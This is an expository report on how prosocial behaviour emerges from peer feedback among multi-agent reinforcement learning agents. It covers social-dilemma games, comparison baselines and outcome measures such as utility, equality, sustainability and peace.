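# Prosocial behaviour learned from peer feedback in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how it is produced, measured and tested

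## Learning agents, social dilemmas and feedback from peers

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result for that agent alone. When every agent learns only from its own reward, the group often settles into behaviour that leaves all its members worse off than they could have been, such as depleting a shared resource or leaving a shared chore undone. One remedy is to make each agent's reward depend partly on how the group fares. Another is to let the agents influence one another through gifts, penalties or a record of past conduct, and see whether they learn to cooperate.

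### How several agents learn at once

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it has observed. Usually a neural network holds the policy, and learning consists of adjusting the network's parameters. The environment reward is what the task itself pays, before any feedback from other agents. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish, and later rewards usually count for less:

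$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a default of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting matters for cooperation because cooperating often means giving up reward now for a benefit later.

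In the policy gradient, a common learning method, the agent plays an episode and the algorithm compares the agent's return with a baseline, roughly the expected return. The algorithm then makes the actions just taken slightly more probable if the return was above the baseline, or slightly less probable if it was below. The calculation uses no other agent's return. An agent that learns this way, maximising its own return and treating the other agents as part of the environment, is an independent learner, and it is "selfish" only in this sense.

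Some algorithms are proven to reach the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action. The proof does not carry over to independent learners, which treat other agents as part of the environment, because what an action earns depends on what the others do, and the others are changing their policies at the same time. Leibo and colleagues accepted this as a simplification. Their agents did not reason about one another's learning, and each experienced the other only as a slow change in its environment.

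### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, shows that selfish learners can fail to cooperate even when the other agents' behaviour is not changing. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's own payoff and the second is the other's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
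|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation to defect on a cooperator, T = 3; the reward for mutual cooperation, R = 2; the punishment for mutual defection, P = 1; and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, S = 0. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each.

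The same thing can be put in terms of learning. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Weighting the four payoffs by how often they occur, the agent's expected payoff works out at

$$1 + 2q - p.$$

Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by exactly 1 and raises the other's by exactly 2. A policy-gradient learner therefore lowers its probability of cooperating, $p$, at every value of the other agent's probability, $q$. Two such learners that start out cooperating 90 per cent of the time earn 1.9 each, but their payoffs gradually fall to 1 as they learn to defect. Although $q$ is falling too, each agent still increases its own payoff by lowering $p$. The poor outcome results from the incentives rather than a failure to learn.

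The game's strategic character depends only on the order of its payoffs, and stays the same as long as T > R > P > S. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, where they use the same game with 3 subtracted from every payoff.

That chain of inequalities includes two separate motives for defecting. Greed is T > R, meaning that exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it. Fear is P > S, meaning that if the other agent defects, defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) quantifies greed as T − R and fear as P − S, both of which equal 1 here.

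Other games contain only fear or only greed. Stag Hunt, in the version Leibo and colleagues give, has fear but no greed. Its payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, so cooperating is better whenever the other agent cooperates more than half the time. Their version of Chicken has greed but no fear. Its payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector, 1 for a lone cooperator and 0 for mutual defection, so cooperating is better when the other agent cooperates *less* than half the time. The other agent's learning matters in these two games because it can change which action is better. A remedy for one motive may also leave the other untouched. For example, reassuring an agent that its partner will cooperate is enough in Stag Hunt but doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent would still gain by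 defecting.

Leibo and colleagues count all three games as social dilemmas. They require that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting one another (2R > T + S, here 4 against 3), and that greed, fear or both are present. The payoffs need not be equal across agents; *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies such conditions to each agent's payoffs separately. The same inequalities apply to sequential environments, where cooperating takes a long series of actions rather than a single move.

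### Three senses of "prosocial"

From here on, prosocial behaviour means behaviour that raises the group's total environment reward. This follows *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), which applies the word to behaviours that increase the sum of all agents' rewards. The definition is less settled outside machine learning. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites Pfattheicher (2022) for the finding that more than 74 per cent of published articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism contain no relevant definition. Many psychologists require an intention to benefit someone else, which is harder to establish for a small neural network than an increase in total reward.

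Prosocial behaviour is easy to confuse with costly help and with obeying a norm. Biologists often call costly help altruism. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a study of rescue behaviour in ants, separates cooperation, which benefits both sides, from altruism, which benefits others at a cost or serious risk to the actor. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), complying with a norm means only avoiding whatever the group treats as punishable, and many things that human groups treat as punishable have no direct effect on anyone's material welfare.

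Suppose two agents, A and B, share an orchard, and their group penalises picking blue berries, which are harmless and which nobody else needs. Three possible actions by A show how the senses differ. Each number is the change in environment reward compared with A not taking that action.

| What A does | A | B | Group | Which sense applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears a ditch that waters both agents' trees | +1 | +1 | +2 | Prosocial |
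| Carries two apples to B, one of which spoils on the way | −2 | +1 | −1 | Costly help |
| Leaves the blue berries unpicked | −1 | 0 | −1 | Obeying a norm |

The Prisoner's Dilemma does not separate these behaviours. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other 2, so it is costly help and also raises the total payoff. If the group penalises defection, cooperating is also obedience to a norm. An experiment in which agents learn to cooperate in that game therefore cannot show which of the three they have learned. The ditch example has a different problem, which is that even a purely selfish agent would clear the ditch.

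A group can raise its total reward while one member takes nearly all of it, so the total may not be the only measure one wants. Du and colleagues list alternatives, such as the reward of the worst-off agent.

### What peers can do

Peer feedback is any signal from other agents about an agent's conduct that changes what that agent is rewarded for or how it is treated. A gift is reward that one agent passes to another. A sanction is feedback that makes the recipient worse off, such as a penalty, a time-out or a mark of disapproval. A reputation is a record of others' judgements of an agent's past conduct that affects the agent's later reward or treatment. Researchers use the term peer incentivization when agents directly add to or subtract from one another's rewards during learning. The recipient then learns from a shaped reward, which is the environment reward plus what its peers have added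 minus what they have taken away.

If B gives A an amount $g$ each time A cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's expected payoff becomes $1 + 2q - p + gp$. When $g$ is above 1, A learns to raise $p$ instead of lowering it. A penalty for defecting has the same threshold. A signal that is fairly small relative to the payoffs can therefore reverse the direction of learning. Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten leaves the dilemma unchanged but raises the threshold to 10.

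A gift out of B's own reward leaves the group's total reward unchanged, but peer punishment lowers it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), a study of evolutionary game models, describes peer punishment as destroying value twice, because the punisher and the punished agent both lose and nobody gains. However, gifts must continue for as long as the good behaviour lasts, while a penalty that everyone avoids uses up little reward.

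It is harder to explain why B would give A anything. If B gives A 1.5 for cooperation that is worth 2 to B, both end up 0.5 ahead. But within a single round, once A has cooperated, B does better still by keeping the 1.5. The gift benefits B only if A learns from it and acts differently later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the difficulty to this delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode, whereas the recipient's behaviour typically shifts only after many updates spread over several episodes. A selfish learner may therefore stop giving before it can discover that giving works. Punishment has the same problem, and it is worse when there are many agents because of the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains if wrongdoers are punished but each agent does best if another does the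 punishing.

### Why not write a cooperative reward?

Given these complications, it would seem simpler for the designer to reward every agent for the group's total. This is sometimes the right choice, but it may not be possible, for two reasons.

A reward that serves the whole group is hard to write. The designer has to decide what is good for the group, including what is fair, and then get agents to learn from the reward. Du and colleagues note that when a whole team receives a single score, an agent that stood idle gets the same score as the agent that earned it, and some agents turn lazy. Yang and colleagues add that training on a global reward scales badly to large populations. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) argues that many norms in human groups are invisible even to the people who follow them, so a designer cannot simply write them in beforehand and agents will often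 have to learn them from how others react.

The other reason is ownership, and it seems to me the weightier of the two only where agents really do belong to different parties.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues imagine an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This suits its user, but it ruins booking for everyone once everyone has such an assistant. No single designer could give all those assistants a cooperative reward. Hammond and colleagues judge that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. Wang and colleagues similarly object that reward shaping by a central supervisor assumes someone can force the agents to be prosocial.

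This objection applies in part to peer feedback. An owner who would refuse a cooperative reward could also build an agent that ignores gifts and penalties from strangers. This problem rarely arises in simulations, because the experimenter adds the incoming feedback to the reward from which the recipient learns. Between real owners, the feedback would have to consist of something they already value, such as money, access or willing partners, and somebody would have to run the monitoring and payment systems. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that these methods had so far worked only with relatively simple learning agents and environments.

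The main question is when selfish learners become prosocial because of what their peers do, and how one can tell. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the cause. Agents may cooperate because the environment makes it profitable anyway, as with the ditch, or because the designer has given them a built-in social preference. They may also collect a great deal of shaped reward from one another while the group's environment reward does not rise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the comparison with agents that get no feedback is easy, because two independent learners without feedback drift to defection and any lasting departure from that needs a cause. In a richer environment, nobody knows beforehand what the same agents would have done without feedback, so the experimenter has to run them without it.

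## Setting up an environment and comparison agents

Running the same agents without feedback is informative only if they then fail to cooperate. The first step is therefore to choose an environment where selfish agents don't learn to cooperate, and to confirm this. Most experiments use the same few games, which are small enough to train agents in many times.

### The standard environments

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents repeatedly play the game from the payoff table, and each sees what both did in the previous round. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies A's last move. If A always cooperates, it earns 2 every round, which with discounting is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$. If A always defects, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $3+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is better whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma =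 0.99$, cooperating is worth 200 and defecting 102. A purely selfish agent can therefore do best by cooperating, even with its rewards unchanged. B's retaliation is already a form of peer feedback, so an experimenter who adds gifts or fines to the iterated game needs comparison agents with the same memory. Otherwise, cooperation caused by retaliation may be attributed to the gifts or fines.

In Coin, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin gives an agent +1, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent gets −2. Cooperating means leaving coins of the other agent's colour alone. The harm is immediate and has one culprit and one victim, so it is easy to trace.

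Harvest is a game of restraint in which agents earn +1 for each apple they eat, and apples grow back faster where more of them remain. In the version from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the chance that an apple reappears on an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within a radius of two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
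|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 10 steps |

Apples regrow in an empty spot ten times more slowly when two apples remain nearby than when five do. Once none remain nearby, regrowth there stops until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The agent that eats an apple gets all of the reward for it, but slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. Firing it doesn't directly change any agent's reward.

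*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) describes Cleanup, an environment in which apples in an orchard grow more slowly as waste fills a river some distance away, and stop growing when the waste passes a critical level. Episodes begin with no apples and no growth, so an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and agents that stay in the orchard can eat the apples that grow because of it.

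The rules vary between papers, even for games with the same name. In Wang and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup, an agent loses 1 point for firing the beam, and the agent it hits loses 50 points instead of getting a time-out. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the name Harvest for a different game, in which an agent gets 1 point for picking a young plant, while picking a mature one gives both agents 2 points.

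### Checking that an environment is a dilemma

A grid game has no payoff table, and each agent has a vast number of possible policies instead of two moves. Leibo and colleagues estimate a table by experiment. They collect a set of cooperative policies and a set of selfish ones, draw a policy for each of the two agents, run an episode, and record the returns in the matching cell. They repeat this until the averages settle. The inequalities for T, R, P and S apply to the resulting empirical payoff matrix as before.

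The scores in Coin can be worked out by hand. Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 in each agent's colour. A cooperative agent takes only coins of its own colour, a greedy agent takes any coin, and when both want the same coin, each gets it half the time. Two cooperative agents score 50 each. When a greedy agent plays a cooperative one, the greedy agent takes all 50 coins of its own colour and half of the other's, and scores 75. The cooperative agent collects 25 coins but loses 2 points for each of the 25 that the greedy agent took, so it scores −25. Two greedy agents each collect 50 coins and lose 50 points, so both score zero.

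| | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 50, 50 | −25, 75 |
| Agent is greedy | 75, −25 | 0, 0 |

Here T = 75, R = 50, P = 0 and S = −25, which is the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S). Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 25. If the agents took turns exploiting each other, each would average 25, less than the 50 from mutual cooperation. With trained agents, the assumption about contested coins is no longer needed, because the episodes show which agent gets there first.

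When agents are trained, the experimenter has to decide which of their policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues did this for Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples that reappear after a fixed delay and can fire a beam that puts the other in time-out. They measured how often an agent fired. Agents trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs fired little, so their policies were used as the cooperative ones. The selfish policies came from agents trained with scarce apples and long time-outs. Most of the settings that passed the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but some settings failed the test. Leibo and colleagues applied the same procedure to Wolfpack, a game where two hunters earn more by catching prey together, and found Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings. An experimenter who changes the number of apples or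 the length of a time-out should therefore repeat the test.

Passing the check establishes what the incentives are, but gives little indication of what agents will learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection went up in Gathering and down in Wolfpack. The hard skill in Gathering is aiming a beam at a moving rival, which is defection, while in Wolfpack it is coordinating a hunt, which is cooperation. If a feedback method is tested with only one network size, its success might depend on that size.

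With more than two agents, a payoff matrix becomes unwieldy, and a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, can replace it. The diagram plots the payoffs of cooperating and defecting against the number of *other* agents that cooperate. One game that can be plotted this way is Escape Room, from Yang and colleagues. Under the rules in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), pulling a lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. If at least three of five agents pull it in the same step, a door opens and every agent standing at the door gets 10.

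| Other agents at the lever | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for pulling the lever | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Payoff for waiting at the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is better for each agent in every column, so selfish agents all wait and earn nothing. The group's total is highest, at 17, when exactly three agents pull the lever. If all five pull, the total is −5, which is worse than if nobody had. Comparing only "all cooperate" with "all defect" would therefore suggest that cooperation doesn't help the group here. To reach 17, the group needs three agents willing to pull and a way to decide which three.

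### What selfish learners do in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone. It learned to harvest sustainably because all the losses from overharvesting fell on it. Groups of independent learners went through three phases.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents explored more or less at random, eating apples when they came upon them and finding no use for the beam. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each episode, and the total reward was close to its eventual maximum. The agents then learned to head straight for the densest patches and depleted the apples. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through the episode, and the group collected less than half of what it had collected by acting at random. The total reward recovered from about episode 1,500 and ended slightly above its starting level.

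The beam caused the recovery. When apples are scarce, an agent gains by removing a rival that is about to eat one, and the agents learned to do this even as apples became more and more abundant. Because each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, fewer agents harvest at any moment and the apples have time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable and often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

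Firing the beam was prosocial by the definition used so far, because the group's total went up. But Perolat and colleagues describe no sign of agents learning restraint under threat of punishment. They describe agents firing to get the apple, and a frugal rival standing next to an apple is as good a target for that as a greedy one. Anyone who looked only at the total could easily conclude that the agents had learned to police overeating. The same action has the opposite effect in Gathering, a similar game where apples return on a fixed schedule, and Leibo and colleagues treat frequent firing there as the mark of defection.

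A Schelling diagram comparing agents that fire with agents that don't shows how far the recovery fell short. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by firing than by not firing, however many others fired, so selfish agents all end up firing. The average return would have been highest with seven agents not firing. The gains can also go to very few agents. When only one agent in twelve had a working beam, it took over a territory, kept its apples healthy and got more reward than the others, who stripped the rest of the map of apples. On maps with walled regions, where all agents could fire, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the reward for a long time.

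A feedback experiment in Harvest needs two baselines, one with the beam disabled and one with untrained agents that act randomly. Random agents also outperform learners at the lowest point of the depletion phase, so outperforming those learners shows little.

### Agents with built-in social preferences

Experimenters also compare against agents whose concern for others the designer wrote in. These show roughly how much cooperation the environment allows, and whether peers achieve anything that a line in the reward function would not. The simplest is the prosocial reward of Peysakhovich and Lerer, in which agent $i$ learns from a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

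$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so an agent with this reward cooperates when $2\alpha > 1-\alpha$, or $\alpha > 1/3$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, describe such an agent as acting on an "effective" payoff matrix instead of the given one. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the effective payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 when exactly one agent cooperates and 1 for mutual defection, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

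Social value orientation, a notion from social psychology that McKee and colleagues (2020) built into learning agents, expresses the same trade-off as an angle $\phi$. In the form that Mohamed and colleagues use, the designer adds to an agent's reward a term proportional to

$$\cos\phi \cdot (\text{own outcome}) + \sin\phi \cdot (\text{average outcome of the others}).$$

At 0° the agent counts only itself, and at 45° it weights itself and others equally. If that term were the whole reward, the agent would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any angle between about 27° and 90°.

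Peysakhovich and Lerer studied their prosocial reward mainly in Stag Hunts, where mutual cooperation is stable once agents reach it. Making one of two agents prosocial worked almost as well there as making both prosocial, and it could raise even that agent's own long-run payoff. The result has limits, several of which they state themselves. In a fully connected group of five agents, a single prosocial agent had little influence, although one at the centre of a star-shaped network had a lot. In a game where the lowest effort by any member sets everyone's payoff, groups coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial. In a real social dilemma, a selfish partner may exploit the prosocial agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, an agent with $\alpha = 1/2$ keeps cooperating with a defector and earns 0 while its partner earns 3.

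Inequity aversion concerns gaps between agents. In a game with many steps a single reward says little about who is ahead, so Hughes and colleagues (2018), whose formula Mohamed and colleagues restate, keep a fading sum $e_j$ of each agent's recent rewards. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

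The weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the prosocial reward) penalises being behind, and $\beta$ penalises being ahead. Suppose an agent's recent sum is 4, its two peers have 10 and 1, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. It loses 0.5 × 6 / 2 = 1.5 for trailing the first peer and 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.3 for leading the second, 1.8 in total. Aversion to being ahead gives an agent in Cleanup a reason to take its turn at the river, while aversion to being behind gives it a reason to fine whoever is ahead, sometimes excessively. In a Harvest where each hit takes 50 from the target's reward, Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents with full sight of one another's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935.

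Wang and colleagues let an evolutionary process choose these weights. Each agent's reward included the output of a small neural network that took in everyone's recent rewards, and the weights of that network evolved over a population of 50 agents playing in groups of five. When each agent had its own network and the process favoured agents with high returns of their own, the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without such networks, who earned about zero. They did better when cooperators were grouped with cooperators. Agents also did better when all five players shared the same network and the process selected networks by the group's total return. This version performed as well as hand-written inequity aversion, without any special grouping. Its designer no longer picks the weights, but still sets a cooperative objective through the selection rule instead of the reward.

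### Estimating, observing and sharing another's state

All these agents read their peers' rewards directly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do, estimating what it would have earned in their place. A standard social preference then uses these estimates in place of the peers' actual rewards. Over eight training runs per setting, the best of these agents earned more as a group than plain independent learners in Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest. In Escape Room they reached the optimum of 17, while the plain learners never learned to pull the lever. The method depends on agents having similar rewards and a good view. When each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, the performance of the inequity-averse version collapsed.

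The choice of comparison agent matters because a feedback method could match one built-in preference and fall well short of another. In these experiments, the most productive group in Cleanup consisted of benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. It ate 1,530 apples an episode, but its poorest member earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents working from estimates produced about 12 per cent less and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control whose "social" term contained only the agent's own outcome, to isolate the effect of rescaling a reward. In Harvest, that control came first on a welfare score that combines total and balance, so an improvement there need not come from concern for others.

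A self-referencing agent needs an estimate of how its peer is doing and also a reason to act on it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated the two. Their agents have an energy level and earn reward by bringing it closer to a set point. In the simplest of three environments, one agent holds food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other supply. In one condition the holder observes the partner's energy. In another it cannot see the partner's energy, but the partner's shortfall counts towards its own:

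$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}},$$

where $D$ measures the distance from the set point. Merely observing the partner's need produced no helping, and coupling did. Agents with both passed food more selectively, at the moments when the partner was low. The pattern held in a corridor where the holder had to fetch and carry the food. There the two agents survived together for about 300 to 370 steps when the holder could only observe, and for more than 2,000 when a coupled holder had learned to read the partner's state from its outward expression. Oddly, coupling through an untrained, random reading of that expression also prolonged survival in the corridor, though less, and Yoshida and Man leave this unexplained.

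Part of the result follows from the set-up, because knowing that a partner is hungry gives a selfish learner no reason to change if the hunger is not part of its reward and the partner can do nothing in return. The third environment is a better test because an agent there had something to gain from keeping its partner alive. Both agents could move, either could have an accident that left it helpless until the other fed it, and the episode ended if one of them ran out of energy. Observation still did not lead to helping.

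Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the contrast in a hand-written controller that does not learn. In a single choice between eating and passing, the agent switched to passing once the coupling weight reached about 0.91. Removing the coupling, or feeding it the wrong partner's energy, stopped the helping. When energy use was higher, no weight up to 1 saved the partner in time. The result adds little evidence about what learning agents do, but it identifies the coupling as the cause of the helping, because everything else stayed fixed.

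Weights such as 0.5 and 0.91 are picked by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery on behalf of themselves and a partner. They estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome hurt when the participant had made the choice, and used the result, 1.118, as the weight on a guilt penalty for two learning agents. These agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 48.4 per cent for people and 10.1 per cent for agents without guilt. The close match to people is weak evidence for the calibrated weight, because the estimate's standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate itself, and each condition had only one training run. An uncalibrated weight of 1 gave 39.8 per cent, and one run per condition is too few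 to tell whether that difference is real. The calibrated weight also produced the lowest group return, while agents without guilt had the highest.

### Four questions about any feedback mechanism

Four questions help separate peer feedback from what the designer built in: who judges an agent's conduct, by what rule, why the feedback matters to the recipient, and why the giver provides it. The table gives the answers for the time-out beam, inequity aversion, and a gift from B to A after each cooperative move in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

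| | Time-out beam in Harvest | Inequity aversion | Gift from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The agent that fires | No peer; a formula inside each agent | B |
| By what rule? | A learned one: remove whoever competes for apples | Gaps in recent reward, with weights the designer sets | Pay if A cooperated |
| Why does the recipient care? | It loses 25 steps of harvesting | The designer subtracts the penalty from its reward | The experimenter adds the gift to its reward |
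| Why does the giver bother? | It gets the apples | There is no giver | Only if A's later behaviour repays the gift |

Inequity aversion is designed entirely by the experimenter. Once the game's rules are in place, the agents learn for themselves how to use the beam, but their rule for using it does not concern conduct, so it is hardly feedback. The gift lies in between, since B judges A's conduct but the experimenter makes A care about the gift. If the experimenter has also written B's rule and programmed B to give the gift, A's cooperation shows at most that a learner responds to reward.

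## Choosing measures of prosocial behaviour

After choosing a dilemma and a set of comparison agents, an experimenter has to decide what to measure. The obvious choice is the group's total environment reward, but it does not show who earned the reward, when or how. Du and colleagues reviewed papers on social dilemmas in 2023 and found agreement that the total is important but little consensus on how else to measure cooperation.

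### Four measures of outcomes

In 2017, Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for their version of Harvest because no single number adequately described the state of the group. In the formulas below, $R_i$ is agent $i$'s undiscounted return over an episode, $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of steps.

Utility, also called efficiency, is the average return:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i.$$

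Papers scale the total differently. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) divides it by the number of agents, as this report does, while the 2017 formula divides it by the number of steps. If ten agents eat 1,000 apples in 1,000 steps, the first method gives 100 and the second gives 1.

Equality is one minus the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$E = 1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}.$$

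Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. If $k$ of the $N$ agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, equality is $k/N$, so a group scores 0.5 if half its members split all the reward equally. If one agent takes everything, equality is $1/N$, so a group of four cannot score below 0.25. These interpretations hold only if no agent has a negative return. Two agents with returns of 10 and −9 would have an equality of −8.5, which has no meaningful interpretation. Negative returns are common in versions of Harvest and Cleanup where an agent hit by a beam loses 50 points.

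Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward. In an episode of 1,000 steps, eating at a steady rate throughout gives about 500. Eating at a steady rate until the apples run out halfway gives about 250. Each agent counts equally, however much it eats. If one agent eats 100 apples at step 200 on average and another eats a single apple at step 900, sustainability is 550, although the average apple was gone by about step 207.

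Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning not in time-out:

$$P = N-\frac{\text{steps spent in time-out, summed over agents}}{T}.$$

If 12 agents are hit 100 times in total over 1,000 steps, and the effect of each hit lasts 25 steps, peace is 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) uses all four measures but expresses peace as a proportion, which is 79 per cent in this example.

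Other 2026 papers also use these measures. Altmann and colleagues report sustainability as their main result in Harvest and add the other three in an appendix. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes utility and equality, along with a measure of how evenly agents share the work, which is 0 when one agent does all of it and 1 when every agent does the same amount.

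The four measures can move in opposite directions. In the 2017 experiment, peace rose early in training as agents stopped using the beam, while sustainability was already falling. Later, utility and sustainability recovered as peace declined. A researcher tracking only peace would have thought the group was improving just before it depleted the apples.

### A worked example

Suppose four agents earn 10 each, and four others earn 40, 10, 5 and 5. In the second group, the gaps between pairs of agents are 30, 35, 35, 5, 5 and 0, which add up to 110. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini index is 220 / (2 × 4 × 60) ≈ 0.46 and equality is about 0.54.

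| Measure | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40, 10, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 60 |
| Average (utility) | 10 | 15 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.54 |
| Median | 10 | 7.5 |
| Lowest return | 10 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 10 |

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which here is the fourth root of the product of the four returns. It is higher when the total is larger and when it is split more evenly. The two groups in this example have the same Nash welfare.

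Prosocial behaviour is defined by what it adds to a group's total. The second group has the higher total, but the table does not show what either group would have earned without such behaviour. If selfish agents would also earn 60 in the second group's environment, nobody in that group has acted prosocially. If the first group would have earned 20 without feedback, its members have doubled their total.

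A sensible minimum is to report the total return together with the lowest or median return. Mohamed and colleagues used total and Nash welfare together to choose their settings, and also reported the lowest return.

Equality also depends on the period over which it is measured. If the agents in the second group take turns getting the 40, once each in four episodes, equality is 0.54 in every episode, but each agent averages 15, so equality over the four episodes is 1. To distinguish rotation from fixed roles, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. On a walled map with equally rich regions, its advantage faded. Where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up.

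### Counting environment reward and the cost of feedback

Outcome measures should use environment reward, even though the agents learn from shaped reward. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can send each other 5 points every round, and the experimenter creates those points from nothing. Two defectors who do this each collect 6 points per round, three times what cooperators get without gifts, but only 1 of the 6 comes from the environment. Reputation can also inflate shaped reward. In Wu's experiment, reputation can raise an agent's reward by up to 1 at every step, as much as eating an apple does, so an agent with a good reputation could collect a lot of shaped reward without eating. Wu therefore calculates utility, equality and sustainability from environment reward alone.

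Feedback can also use up reward, which has to be subtracted from the group's total. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the target. Ten hits remove 510 points, so a group that earns 500 points from apples and scores ten hits ends up at −10. Counting only the apples would hide that loss. Gifts leave the total unchanged only if the experimenter subtracts them from the giver's reward. If the experimenter supplies the gifts, the amount given should appear next to the gain, because 30 points of gifts might bring in only 10 extra apples.

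Agents lose little reward to penalties once they learn to avoid them, so results measured only at the end of training leave out the reward agents lost while learning to cooperate.

### Measuring what agents do

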